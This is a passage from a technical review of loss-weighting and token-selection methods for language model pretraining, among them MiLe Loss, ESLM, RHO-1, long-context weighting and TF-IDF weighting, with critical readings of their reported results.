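Lin, Goyal and colleagues remarked that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which gives outliers less weight so that a few bad data points can't dominate. Emphasizing hard examples makes sense if they are mostly real objects that the detector has missed.

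A token can be hard because it is informative, meaning that the model could learn to predict it but hasn't yet, like the year of a siege. It can also be hard because the text is unpredictable at that point, as when a letter mentions one of five friends, or because the token is wrong, like a misprinted year. Extra weight helps most with informative tokens. On unpredictable tokens, no amount of weight can push the loss below the entropy of the text, and on wrong tokens, extra weight trains the model to reproduce the error. In the RHO-1 experiment, the loss on 11% of tokens stayed high throughout training, and focal loss would have kept giving tokens like those nearly full weight.

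Su and colleagues designed MiLe Loss with the second case in mind. In their example, the text "I like playing" continues with "basketball", to which the model gives a probability of only 0.18 because football, golf and other sports take most of the rest. Focal loss counts "basketball" as difficult, although the model's prediction is perfectly sensible. MiLe Loss therefore ignores the observed token's probability when it sets the weight, and uses the predictive entropy H:

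$$\mathcal{L} = -(1+H)^{\gamma}\log p, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The weight is 1 when the model is certain. With γ = 1 and their vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it could reach about 11.4 if the model considered every token equally likely.

Some invented cases show how far this helps. The weights below use γ = 1 for both losses, as the main experiments did.

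| Observed token and the model's prediction | Focal weight | MiLe weight |
|---|---|---|
| A comma, which the model expects with probability 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| The right year, when the model wavers between five years | 0.80 | 2.61 |
| A friend's name, when any of five friends is equally likely | 0.80 | 2.61 |
| A misprinted year, when the model gives the right year 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| The right year, when the model gives a wrong year 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
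| A garbled character, when 1,000 tokens are equally likely | 0.999 | 7.91 |

MiLe Loss gives the friend's name about 2.5 times the comma's weight, compared with 80 times under focal loss. But the name still gets exactly as much weight as the year, which the model could learn, because entropy is high whether a token is inherently unpredictable or the model just hasn't learned to predict it.

MiLe Loss handles the misprint better than focal loss does. The model is confident of the right year, so entropy is low and the misprint gets little extra weight, while focal loss gives it almost the maximum. But a confident mistake by the model also gets little extra weight under MiLe Loss. The rows for the misprint and the confident mistake have the same numbers, so no formula based only on the model's predictions and the observed token's probability can distinguish them. MiLe Loss also gives garbled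 text more weight, relative to the other hard tokens, than focal loss does. Su and colleagues list this as a limitation, because noisy samples tend to have high entropy and too many of them could harm the model.

Separating the cases requires outside information, such as a second model's loss on the same token, which is the idea behind excess loss. Some recent fine-tuning methods avoid the problem by giving less weight, rather than more, to tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

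Another advantage of an entropy weight is that it leaves the optimum unchanged if training treats the weight as a constant in the backward pass. If the gradient also flows through the weight, the model can lower its loss by becoming more certain, and for γ = 1 the best probability for the late train moves from 0.70 to about 0.79. The formula doesn't specify whether the gradient flows through the weight, so anyone who reimplements MiLe Loss should check.

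### What MiLe Loss achieved

Su and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text from 22 domains. They tested them on eight benchmarks of common-sense reasoning. These are the average accuracies with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Model size | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | MiLe Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 468 million | 47.68 | 48.51 | 48.92 |
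| 1.2 billion | 51.83 | 52.82 | 52.70 |
| 6.7 billion | 58.66 | 58.52 | 59.68 |

MiLe Loss beat cross-entropy at every model size, and also when the prompt contained one example or none. The margins are about half a point to a point, and the paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so any single result is weak evidence.

At 1.2 billion parameters, focal loss scored higher than MiLe Loss, but its lead over cross-entropy comes largely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where it scored 62.17% against 55.72%. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are yes, so a model that always answered yes would do about as well as focal loss.

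Giving uncertain tokens extra weight raised the largest model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions answered from memory, from 17.09% to 20.64% with no examples in the prompt and from 26.33% to 28.75% with five. This would fit the idea that the extra weight helps a model store rarer facts. But scores on WebQuestions, a similar test, barely changed (5.22% to 5.02% with no examples, and 14.17% to 14.57% with five). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the model scored around 29–30% with either loss, not far above guessing.

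When the team continued the largest runs to 200 billion tokens, the reported advantage grew from 1.02 to 1.33 points with five examples in the prompt, but shrank from 0.69 to 0.31 points with one.

Perplexity on held-out text was 5.473 with cross-entropy, 5.467 with γ = 0.5, 5.492 with γ = 1 and 6.317 with γ = 5. At γ = 1 the model predicted the rarer tokens better and the common ones very slightly worse, but the common ones are so numerous that average perplexity rose. This looks like a modest shift in capacity toward rarer tokens, as the capacity argument would predict. Whether it is a good trade can't be judged from frequency alone, because it depends on what the rarer tokens are.

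### ESLM and the easiest tenth

*ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) uses a selective loss based on token difficulty. It borrows two measures from finance, where a bank may care more about its worst days than its average day. Value-at-risk at level α is the threshold that only the top 1 − α share of scores exceed, and conditional value-at-risk is the average of the scores above it. ESLM trains on the tokens in each batch whose scores exceed the threshold.

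The method selects tokens in two stages. It first runs each sequence through only the first layer or first few layers of the model, gives every token a rough score, and drops the sequences with the lowest average scores. The full model then processes the remaining sequences and scores each token again. The method excludes tokens that score below a second threshold from the loss, and the optimiser takes a step on the average loss of the remaining tokens. One version uses each token's loss as its score, and another uses predictive entropy.

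ESLM mostly skips the easiest text, so it is less drastic than its financial vocabulary makes it sound. The main experiments used values of α between 0.05 and 0.2, although one side test went up to 0.5. At 0.1, the program keeps the hardest 90% of sequences and then the hardest 90% of their tokens, or about 81% of the batch.

Selecting tokens by loss moves the optimum, because the selection depends on which token came next. If the threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.99 and a comma really follows 99.5% of the time, then once the model's probability for the comma rises above 0.99, the commas drop out of the loss and only the exceptions contribute, which lowers the probability again. The model would settle at 0.99, a small error. Selecting by entropy doesn't move the optimum, but it can skip a position where the model is confidently wrong, and then nothing at that position corrects the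 model. MiLe Loss avoids this problem because it gives every token a weight of at least 1.

Bal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on SlimPajama-6B, a mixture of web pages, books, code and other text with 6 billion tokens. They measured the compute, in estimated arithmetic operations, that each method needed to reach a given loss on held-out text. They highlight a saving of 22.5% over standard training for a model of 350 million parameters, and one of 34% for a model of 774 million that also learned from a smaller model's predictions. For the smallest model, they also tested the parts of the method separately:

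| Training method | Compute to reach a loss of 2.60, relative to standard training |
|---|---|
| Full ESLM, selection by loss | −16% |
| Sequence selection only | −15% |
| Token selection only | −2% |
| Removal of the bottom 10% of tokens by a fixed score | −2% |
| Random token selection | +298% |

Nearly all of the saving comes from skipping whole sequences. Selecting tokens saves 2% by itself, no more than the cruder fixed rule, and adds about one percentage point to the saving from sequence selection. The random baseline's result is odd, because leaving out a random tenth of the tokens should only make the gradient a little noisier. The baseline presumably differed from ESLM in more than the choice of tokens, so comparing the two doesn't show that careful token selection helps much.

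The saving is also theoretical. On the team's hardware, the smallest model reached the target in 5.3 hours with standard training, 9.9 hours with selection by loss and 11.7 hours with selection by entropy. A developer who pays by the hour would therefore spend more with either method today. Bal and colleagues attribute the slowdown to current chips, which are built for dense, regular computation and handle scattered gaps badly.

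With equal compute budgets, token selection had a small effect on benchmark scores. Averaged over nine tests, selection by entropy beat standard training in all six comparisons (three model sizes with two data mixtures each), by 0.03 to 0.73 percentage points. Selection by loss beat it in four, with differences from −0.35 to +0.83. Based on the standard errors of the individual tests, each average for the smallest model has an uncertainty of about 0.6 points. Each score is also the best that the model reached during training, which tends to favor chance fluctuations.

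In the paper's examples, selection by loss favoured technical terms such as "alkanes". Selection by entropy included more punctuation and words like "the" and "of", because it is often unclear where a writer will end a clause, which can make even a comma a hard token.

Bal and colleagues replaced 5% or 10% of the training targets with random tokens, and ESLM still reached its target loss with 5.4% or 5.8% less compute than standard training. They take this as evidence that the method reduces the effect of corrupted data. But selecting tokens by loss is very unlikely to filter out the corruption, because a random token nearly always has a high loss and so is kept. If the method drops a tenth of the tokens but none of the corrupted targets, the corrupted share rises from 5% to about 5.6%. The savings are also much smaller than the 16% on clean data, although the two experiments may not be fully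 comparable. It seems more likely that ESLM still gained from skipping easy sequences, and that the noise reduced the gain.

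## Can a second model pick the tokens worth learning from in pretraining?

A second model that is better at predicting text on a subject can often help distinguish a misprinted year from a correct one that the model in training hasn't learned yet. The second model has a low loss on the correct year, but its loss on the misprint is at least as high as that of the model in training. Several methods therefore compare two models' losses on the same token. The best known, RHO-1, raised average scores on maths tests by 10 to 17 points, far more than MiLe Loss or ESLM gained on their own tests. But most of RHO-1's gain seems to depend on the second model's training data.

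### Learnable but not yet learned

The comparison comes from a method for choosing whole training examples. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, wanted to find the examples that would most reduce a model's loss on held-out data, without training on every candidate to find out. Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, V the held-out data, and (x, y) a candidate example with input x and label y. Bayes' rule gives

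$$\log p(V \mid D, (x,y)) - \log p(V \mid D) \;=\; \log p(y \mid x, D, V) - \log p(y \mid x, D).$$

The left side is how much the candidate would improve predictions of the held-out data. The right side is how much the held-out data would improve predictions of the candidate. Since the two are equal, a developer can train one model on the held-out data and use it to score every candidate.

The equation is exact only for an ideal Bayesian learner. The practical method approximates it by using ordinary gradient training, training the second model on V alone instead of on D and V together, and making the second model small. A candidate's score is the current model's loss on it minus the small model's loss. Mindermann and colleagues named this difference the reducible holdout loss, or RHO-LOSS. At each step, the program draws a large batch, scores every example and trains on those with the highest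 scores.

Redundant examples score low because the current model's loss on them is already low. Mislabelled examples score low because the small model can't predict the wrong label either. Outliers, which resemble little in the held-out data, score low for the same reason. On Clothing-1M, a million web images with many wrong labels, the method matched the accuracy of standard training in 18 times fewer steps and reached a final accuracy 2% higher. The small model could recognise bad examples even though its own accuracy was only 62%.

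Computation falls by a smaller factor than the number of steps, because the model must also process the examples that the method rejects. A forward pass, which only computes predictions, takes about a third as much computation as a full training step. If the method keeps one example in ten, scoring takes about 3.3 times as much computation as training, so taking 18 times fewer steps reduces total computation by a factor of about four. Mindermann and colleagues envisioned developers using spare machines to score examples in parallel. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested the method in language model pretraining, and its main results count scoring as part of the training computation. Lin and colleagues cite that paper for the conclusion that selecting batches isn't computationally efficient.

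### How RHO-1 selects tokens

Lin and colleagues applied the same subtraction to single tokens. This saves some computation because the model being trained already calculates a loss for every token, which is its half of the score.

RHO-1 also changed the second model's training data. In RHO-LOSS, that model trains on a random sample of the same kind of data as the main model, whereas in RHO-1 it trains on text that the developers consider especially good and is called the reference model. To make the maths version, the developers took the same base model that they would later train and gave it three passes over 500 million tokens of mathematics, some written by GPT models and some curated by people.

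The reference model then scores every token in a much larger and messier corpus, here OpenWebMath, which holds about 14 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. As the model in training reads a batch, the program computes each token's excess loss:

$$\Delta_t \;=\; -\log p_t - (-\log p_t^{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \log\frac{p_t^{\text{ref}}}{p_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the current model's probability for the observed token and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. It ranks the tokens in the batch and trains on the top 60% for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, or the top 70% for Mistral-7B. The remaining tokens serve only as context. The selection changes during training, because a token's excess loss shrinks as the model catches up with the reference.

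Four invented tokens from a maths forum illustrate the ranking.

| Observed token | Current model | Reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable: "2" in "the derivative of x² is 2x" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| Already learned: "theorem" after "Pythagorean" | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Noisy: a misprinted "3" in place of the "2" | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.69 |
| Off-topic: "Followers" in a user's profile | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |

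The misprint has a negative score because the reference model gives the right answer a higher probability and so has a higher loss on the wrong one. "Followers" has the lowest score because extra training on worked solutions made the reference model worse at predicting forum clutter than the base model it started from.

The already learned token ranks second, although the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. Excess loss puts easy tokens in the middle of the ranking, so selecting the top 60% of tokens includes many of them. They do little harm because their gradients are tiny. RHO-1 may therefore work more by removing noise and off-topic text than by concentrating on learnable tokens. Lin and colleagues found that the tokens their method selected from OpenWebMath were mostly closely related to mathematics.

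Selection by excess loss also pulls the model's probabilities towards those of the reference model. Suppose again that trains are "late" 70% of the time and "full" 30%, that the reference model gives "late" a probability of 0.95, and that the program keeps every token with positive excess loss. A model with the correct 0.70 would train on each "late" and skip each "full" until it also reached 0.95. The proportions in the corpus wouldn't matter, as long as both words appeared. A looser cut-off would weaken the pull. The reference model can't add a fact that the corpus lacks, but it strongly influences which of the corpus's continuations the model learns to predict.

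Bayes' rule implies that the method should do this. If curated mathematics replaces the held-out data, the tokens with high scores are those that would help the model predict curated mathematics.

### What the token trajectories show

Lin and colleagues motivated their method with the loss trajectories described earlier. The loss fell on only 26% of held-out tokens. On the others, it stayed low, stayed high or rose.

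These categories are rougher than they sound. The team fitted a straight line to each token's loss across checkpoints saved every billion tokens, and counted a change of more than 0.2 nats as a fall or a rise. If the loss changed less than that, they called it low if it ended below the average and high if it ended above. A few very hard tokens can raise the average a lot, so the model may still predict some tokens with "low" loss badly.

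A rising loss does not always mean that the model got worse. If a model learns that a comma follows "her brother" 80% of the time, its loss on every "Tom" in that position may rise while its predictions improve overall. Lin and colleagues also looked at tokens whose loss kept fluctuating. Many came from gibberish, timetables and bibliographies, but others were conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks in ordinary prose, where the team accepts that fluctuation may be normal.

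The trajectories show that most tokens don't improve during continual pretraining, but only a comparison between trained models can show whether leaving those tokens out would help the model learn the rest.

### The reported gains

Lin and colleagues continued pretraining both models on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, with and without selection. They tested the four resulting models on nine sets of maths questions, with a few worked examples in each prompt. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. The last row gives results after the team fine-tuned all four on 69,000 solutions that use a code interpreter. All numbers are percentage accuracy.

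| Test | 1.1B, all tokens | 1.1B, RHO-1 | 7B, all tokens | 7B, RHO-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tests | 21.6 | 38.1 | 55.8 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.4 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 66.9 |
| MATH | 2.4 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| MMLU, science and maths subjects | 23.0 | 24.7 | 52.6 | 54.6 |
| After fine-tuning, average of seven tests | 50.7 | 56.9 | 72.6 | 75.3 |

The scores are now dated, but the gaps between the paired runs still matter, and they vary widely by benchmark. The smaller model gained 32 points on MAWPS, a set of simple word problems, but less than two on the MMLU subjects, which test textbook knowledge.

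In a more general experiment, the team trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and maths, most of which were already in its original pretraining data. Selection raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points, with gains above 10 in code and maths. The team had trained the reference model for this run on 1.9 billion tokens from open datasets such as Tulu-v2 and OpenHermes-2.5, which consist largely of instructions and good responses to them.

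Fine-tuning closes much of the gap. On the six maths tests that appear both before and after it, the advantage of selection falls from 21.2 points to 6.4 for the smaller model, and from 10.4 to 2.8 for the larger one. The code interpreter may narrow the gap by removing arithmetic errors. But the fine-tuning data also gave the baseline many worked solutions to word problems, and the RHO-1 models had already benefited indirectly from such solutions through the reference model.

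### Better selection or extra data?

The reference model trained on 500 million tokens that had no influence on the baseline. One of the synthetic sources, MetaMath, rewrites and extends the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. RHO-1 didn't train on these questions either, but they affected, through the reference model, which OpenWebMath tokens it learned from. The comparison therefore measures the combined value of selection and the extra data.

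Lin and colleagues report that the RHO-1 model's loss on MetaMath also fell much further than the baseline's. MetaMath was part of the reference model's training data, so this confirms that the RHO-1 model moved towards that data, but it isn't independent evidence that the model got better at mathematics.

As further evidence, they report that across five checkpoints of a training run, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH rises as the loss on selected tokens falls and as the loss on unselected tokens rises. But all three quantities change steadily during such a run, so they would correlate even if the rising loss on unselected tokens did not help the model.

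A better test removes the curated data. Lin and colleagues did this in their "self-reference" setting by training the reference model on OpenWebMath itself. They also replaced excess loss with three other selection rules. One kept the tokens on which the reference model had the lowest loss, another kept those where it had the lowest predictive entropy, and a third kept only tokens that passed both tests. These rules discard the hardest tokens, whereas ESLM discards the easiest. The table gives average accuracy for TinyLlama on six of the maths tests.

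| Reference model and selection rule | Share of tokens kept | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None, all tokens | 100% | 21.5 |
| OpenWebMath, low entropy | 70% | 23.0 |
| OpenWebMath, low loss | 70% | 23.9 |
| OpenWebMath, low loss and low entropy | 60% | 24.8 |
| Curated maths, high excess loss | 60% | 44.1 |

(The last row is an average of the scores Lin and colleagues report for the main experiment on the same six tests.) The gain is 22.6 points with curated data and at most 3.3 without it. The 3.3 is the best result from 21 combinations of rule and threshold. Still, 19 of the 21 beat standard training, so filtering probably helps a little by itself. The other two kept only half of the tokens.

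The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model, because the scoring rule changed too. Excess loss might have done better than the other rules with a reference trained on OpenWebMath, but it would have had to do much better to close a 19-point gap.

Another of Lin and colleagues' experiments fits the same explanation. They used TinyLlama as the reference for Llama-2-7B, a model about six times its size, and the average score rose only from 43.5% to 44.4%. If the reference model's job were just to spot noise and irrelevant text, a small one should manage, as it did for RHO-LOSS. If a large part of the benefit lies in what the reference model knows about solving problems, a weak reference has less to pass on. (Llama-2 also differs from Mistral in other ways, so this is suggestive at best.)

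The most useful missing comparison is a baseline trained on both OpenWebMath and the 500 million curated tokens. The main results also omit the reference model's own test scores. If three passes over the curated set are enough to reach 38%, a developer could stop there and skip the large corpus. Both comparisons would take little compute by the standards of the field, since the smaller model needed about three and a half hours on 32 GPUs to train on its 15 billion tokens.

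RHO-1 is still a sensible option for a developer with a small amount of excellent data and a large amount of mediocre data, because it uses the good data to filter the rest. It is unclear whether this works better than simply mixing the two.

### What other groups have found

Lin and colleagues' public repository provides the trained models and instructions for evaluating them, but no instructions for training. Other groups have had to build their own versions.

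Chai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training*, came closest to repeating the main experiment. They also trained TinyLlama on OpenWebMath with a reference model that had learned from synthetic and curated mathematics. With half the tokens left out, the average over nine tests was 27.3%, against 17.8% with standard training. GSM8K rose from 3.6% to 11.8%, but MMLU fell from 21.7% to 18.7%. The average improved, as in the original experiment, but the gain of 9.5 points was little more than half the original 16.5, and both models scored well below Lin and colleagues' versions. The two experiments differed in learning rate, share of tokens kept and how gradients were computed, so the gap has several possible causes. This is a useful replication of the overall effect, but it can't show where the effect comes from because the baseline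 again had no access to the curated data.

RHO-1 looks less promising for training from scratch. Bal and colleagues compared it with their own method, ESLM, which needs no reference model. They used their smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) and gave each method the same compute budget. RHO-1 averaged 38.53% across nine benchmarks, compared with 38.52% for standard training. Bal and colleagues had little reason to tune a rival method carefully, and a model this small is close to guessing on several of the benchmarks. But the result fits the idea that RHO-1 mainly helps by steering a capable model towards a particular domain, since this experiment had neither a capable model nor an especially narrow domain.

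There is little evidence on large models. Lin and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, and suggest that very large models trained on large corpora may learn to focus on useful data without help. Chai and colleagues ran models of up to 40 billion parameters, but only to measure speed. Later work, such as *ssToken* (2025), also selects tokens in fine-tuning, where the examples are usually much cleaner than web pages.

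### Tokens that need a long memory

A reference model can be useful even when it has less information than the model in training, if the difference between them shows what predicting a particular token requires. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) used this idea in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* to train models to use long texts.

Their main model, Llama-3 8B, could originally read about 8,000 tokens at a time. They extended this to 32,000 and continued training on old books. Most words in a novel depend on the last few sentences, but some depend on something much earlier, such as the name of a character who returns after several chapters. To find these, they compared the probability from the model that reads the long context with that from a model limited to 8,000 tokens:

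$$s_t \;=\; \left|\,\log p_t^{\text{long}} - \log p_t^{\text{short}}\,\right|$$

A returning character's name scores high because the long context makes it easier to predict. Taking the absolute value also gives high scores to tokens that the short-context model predicts better, on the theory that the long-context model could still learn them. Trivial tokens and tokens that are hard for both models score near zero.

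They tried two ways to turn scores into weights. The sparse version kept the top 20% or 40% of tokens and dropped the rest. The dense version kept every token and mixed its score with a constant, so even a token that scored zero had a weight of 0.75. The short-context model was either a frozen copy of the original or the model in training, run again with a shorter context.

The table shows the main results and three variants of the scoring rule. LongBench and RULER test how well the model uses long texts, while MMLU tests whether it still handles short ones.

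| Training method | MMLU | LongBench | RULER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, equal weights | 63.44 | 44.37 | 89.87 | 65.89 |
| Top 40%, frozen scorer | 63.73 | 45.09 | 90.37 | 66.40 |
| Dense weights, model scores itself | 62.92 | 45.09 | 90.07 | 66.02 |
| Top 20%, model scores itself | 60.24 | 46.48 | 90.42 | 65.71 |
| Top 40%, only tokens the short-context model predicts better | 64.06 | 40.29 | 77.71 | 60.69 |
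| Mostly random 40%, plus strongly long-range tokens | 62.68 | 45.79 | 90.29 | 66.25 |
| Mostly random 40%, plus strongly learnable tokens | 63.45 | 44.36 | 89.47 | 65.76 |

The best version beats weighting all tokens equally by half a point on average. Keeping only 20% of tokens gives the best LongBench score but lowers the MMLU score by three points. The MMLU score drops because, when the model scores itself, the long and short contexts are identical for the first 8,000 tokens of each text. Those tokens all score zero, so the model never trains on them.

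The variant that keeps only tokens the short-context model predicts better is nearly RHO-1's rule, with the short-context model as the reference. It did worst of all on long texts. A reference model can only help select tokens that it predicts well, so a short-context one misses tokens that depend on distant text. The same problem might affect any reference model that lacks a skill the new model is supposed to learn.

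The last two rows come closest to testing random selection. These variants scored a token zero unless one model gave it at least twice the probability the other did, and between 85% and 95% of tokens scored zero. The program filled the rest of the 40% quota at random, so random tokens made up roughly 60–90% of those it kept. Even so, one variant came within 0.15 points of the best method and the other almost matched equal weights. A model can apparently skip 60% of the tokens, chosen largely by chance, and lose very little. Training on fewer tokens is unlikely by itself to explain RHO-1's large gain, but a small gain from any selection method is weak evidence without a random control at the same ratio.

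Helm and colleagues also tried scorers from the same family as the main model, including one with a billion parameters. With dense weights, this small scorer slightly outperformed the frozen 8-billion-parameter model on all three tests. But the frozen scorer did poorly when they extended the context window of Phi-2, a smaller model, from 2,000 tokens to 32,000. They suggest that the model in training had moved too far from its scorer. The method also needs a competent language model as scorer, so they don't recommend it for the early stages of training from scratch.

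In these experiments the short-context scorer mostly has no information from special training data to pass on, so they test selection more cleanly than the main RHO-1 results do. Their gains are also much smaller, though they use different tests and stronger base models.

### Do skipped tokens save time?

The smaller RHO-1 model and its baseline both processed 15 billion tokens in training. Lin and colleagues list 15 billion for the baseline but 9 billion for the RHO-1 model, because they count only the tokens that entered its loss. This 40% reduction is therefore a poor measure of the difference in computation.

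After the forward pass, each training step has a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. The forward pass must include the skipped tokens because later tokens use them as context. The backward pass includes them too, because the loss on a kept token depends on how the model represented the skipped tokens it uses as context, and the gradient has to flow back through those positions.

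Chai and colleagues calculated that dropping tokens from the loss saves computation in only the last of TinyLlama's 22 layers. Dropping 40% of tokens therefore shortens the backward pass by about 1.8% and total training time by about 1.2%. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) reports the same problem with draft models, which propose text for a larger model to check. The researchers first tried token selection but got no meaningful speedup, so they switched to dropping whole samples, which skips both the forward and backward passes. ESLM's savings likewise came almost entirely from dropping sequences.

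A reference model adds computation. A standard training step takes about three units per token, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. A reference model of the same size adds a fourth unit for its own forward pass. Training the reference model on three passes over 500 million tokens adds about 0.3 units more when spread over 15 billion tokens. RHO-1 therefore needs roughly 40% more computation per token than its baseline, although the team could compute the scores in advance and reuse them. The extra computation reduces RHO-1's reported advantage of reaching the baseline's accuracy five to ten times faster, but doesn't eliminate it. In Bal and colleagues' experiments, RHO-1 took nearly twice as long as ESLM, which was itself slower than standard training.

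Chai and colleagues built a system called Centrifuge to save training time by skipping tokens. It discards the gradients that would reach skipped tokens from later ones, then removes the skipped positions from the backward pass. This leaves smaller matrices that ordinary software handles quickly. Existing software for matrices with many zeros helps only when more than 95% of the entries are zero, and at 40% it was ten times slower than ordinary multiplication. Centrifuge no longer computes the exact gradient of the selective loss, because the model stops learning how to represent skipped tokens as useful context. In their tests, the training loss still followed almost the same path.

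Centrifuge cut total training time by 18–35% on models from 1.1 to 40 billion parameters when it skipped half the tokens. But its forward pass took about as long as in standard training, so the timings evidently leave out the reference model. The last column below adds a second forward pass to estimate the total time with a reference model of the same size.

| Seconds per million tokens | Standard training | Centrifuge | Centrifuge with reference model |
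|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 80 | 60 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1,558 | 1,064 | 1,584 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 2,764 | 1,804 | 2,614 |
| ALIA, 40B | 352 | 265 | 381 |

ALIA ran on faster hardware. For three of these four models, the reference pass would use up the whole saving. A developer could recover the saving by storing the scores and reusing them for several training runs, or by using a much smaller reference model. Smaller scoring models worked well for long-context training, but in the RHO-1 experiment with Llama-2, the small reference model improved results by less than a point.

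## Can the loss be weighted by factual or numerical content?

The most direct way to reduce errors such as a wrong year would be to give years, names and quantities more weight in the loss than commas. A program first has to find these tokens, and researchers have tried using word counts, software that recognises names, a token's position in its sentence, and a second model trained to predict which tokens are worth learning. Number-aware losses instead vary the penalty according to which wrong number the model gives more probability to.

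### Word counts

Search engines have long used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a score that is high for words that are common in one document and rare in others. Li, Larson and Leach turned it into a token weight. If token i appears $\mathrm{tf}_i$ times in its own sequence and occurs in $\mathrm{df}_i$ of the N sequences the program has recently read, its weight is

$$w_i' = \mathrm{tf}_i\left[\ln\frac{1+N}{1+\mathrm{df}_i} + 1\right],$$

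which the program then divides by the average weight in the batch. It counts over 16 batches instead of the whole corpus, so with eight sequences per batch N is 128. In the team's example, a short paragraph about Einstein, "relativity" and "gravity" get high weights, and "the" and "and" get low ones.

In longer text the formula can do the opposite. The bracket only ranges from 1, for a token found in every sequence, to about 5.2, for a token found in one, but the count that multiplies it has no such limit. In a 256-token block, the length the team used, a comma might easily appear 12 times. Before rescaling, it would get a weight of 12, while a year that appears once would get 5.2. If the team's code follows the published formula, the comma may therefore count more than twice as much as the year.

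The experiments measured memorisation, meaning word-for-word recitation of training text. Li, Larson and Leach mixed ten copies each of 100 Wikipedia passages into 20,000 other sequences and trained five models for one pass over this data. They gave each model the opening of a passage and measured the longest run of tokens that its continuation shared with the original. Most runs used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. The table also shows exact-match accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer.

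| Model | Longest shared run, equal weights | Longest shared run, TF-IDF | SQuAD, equal weights | SQuAD, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B, LoRA | 3.23 | 3.22 | 24.6% | 23.9% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, all parameters | 8.30 | 3.50 | 79.0% | 78.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, LoRA | 2.44 | 2.07 | 54.6% | 54.3% |
| GPT-J 6B, LoRA | 4.46 | 3.55 | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 3.48 | 2.98 | 88.6% | 87.5% |
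| Llama-2 13B, LoRA | 3.90 | 3.17 | 89.3% | 87.9% |

The average reduction with LoRA is 14%, but those shared runs are only two to four tokens long, and two texts about the same battle could share that much by chance. The 58% reduction with all parameters is more impressive because the equally weighted model sometimes recited 128 tokens in a row. However, that setting is also very sensitive to the learning rate, and the model memorised so heavily at the rate used for LoRA that the team halved the rate. Lowering it further without weighting, or shuffling the same weights at random between tokens, might also have reduced recitation, but the team tried neither.

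Another, less favorable explanation for the reduction is that the formula may give relatively little weight to words that occur only once in a passage. A model needs those words to recite the passage.

Perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved in five of the six comparisons. SQuAD accuracy fell in all six, by 0.3 to 1.4 points, which Li, Larson and Leach consider negligible. The drop looks to me too small to matter much in practice, though six falls out of six are unlikely to be pure noise. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can state a fact without being given a passage, so it is not evidence about factual accuracy. Li, Larson and Leach also point out that tokenisers split rare words into common pieces, which dilutes the weight given to those words.

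### Names, dates and the ends of sentences

A more targeted approach is to look for names and dates directly. *REALM* (2020) describes a model that learns by filling in hidden words using documents it retrieves. Its salient span masking method finds named entities with a trained tagger and dates with a simple text pattern, then hides one of them in each sentence. This is a kind of selective loss because the loss covers only the hidden words, but hiding a word also changes the model's input. The REALM team acknowledged that some hidden words can be predicted without knowledge of the world.

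Later work used the technique to train search agents. *MaskSearch* (2025) uses a language model to pick out technical terms and numbers as well as names and dates, hides up to four of them in a paragraph, and trains a model to find the missing words by searching.

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) weighted tokens by their position in the sentence instead. One of their models wrote that an actor's father "is a Lutheran minister", and the sentence becomes false only after "is". Their sentence-completion loss therefore gives the first part of every sentence a weight of 0 and trains on the rest. Because the weight depends largely on position, the method mostly avoids the bias towards favoured tokens.

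They continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, with the article's title in front of each sentence so that a sentence beginning with "He" still had a name attached. The table shows the results when the model continued true statements, using a sampling method that becomes less random as a sentence goes on. A named-entity error is a name that does not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The third column gives the share of continuations that a separate model classified as following from Wikipedia.

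| Further training | Named-entity errors | Supported by Wikipedia | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| Wikipedia | 42.7% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| Wikipedia with titles | 27.6% | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| Wikipedia with titles, second half of each sentence only | 23.6% | 17.4% | 14.4% |

The titles account for most of the fall in errors, but adding them changes the input, not the loss weights. The selective loss cuts errors by another 4 points and doubles the share of supported continuations. It also nearly doubles repetition, which may explain some of the reduction in errors, since a model that repeats itself has fewer chances to introduce a wrong name. With ordinary sampling, where repetition stayed below 2%, the selective loss still cut errors from 34.4% to 31.6%, so repetition probably doesn't explain the whole reduction.

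Splitting sentences at a random point, or at the main verb found by a parser, worked about as well as splitting them in half. This suggests the method does not depend on identifying the factual tokens precisely. A model trained on a random half of the tokens would have been a useful comparison.

### Weights learned from questions

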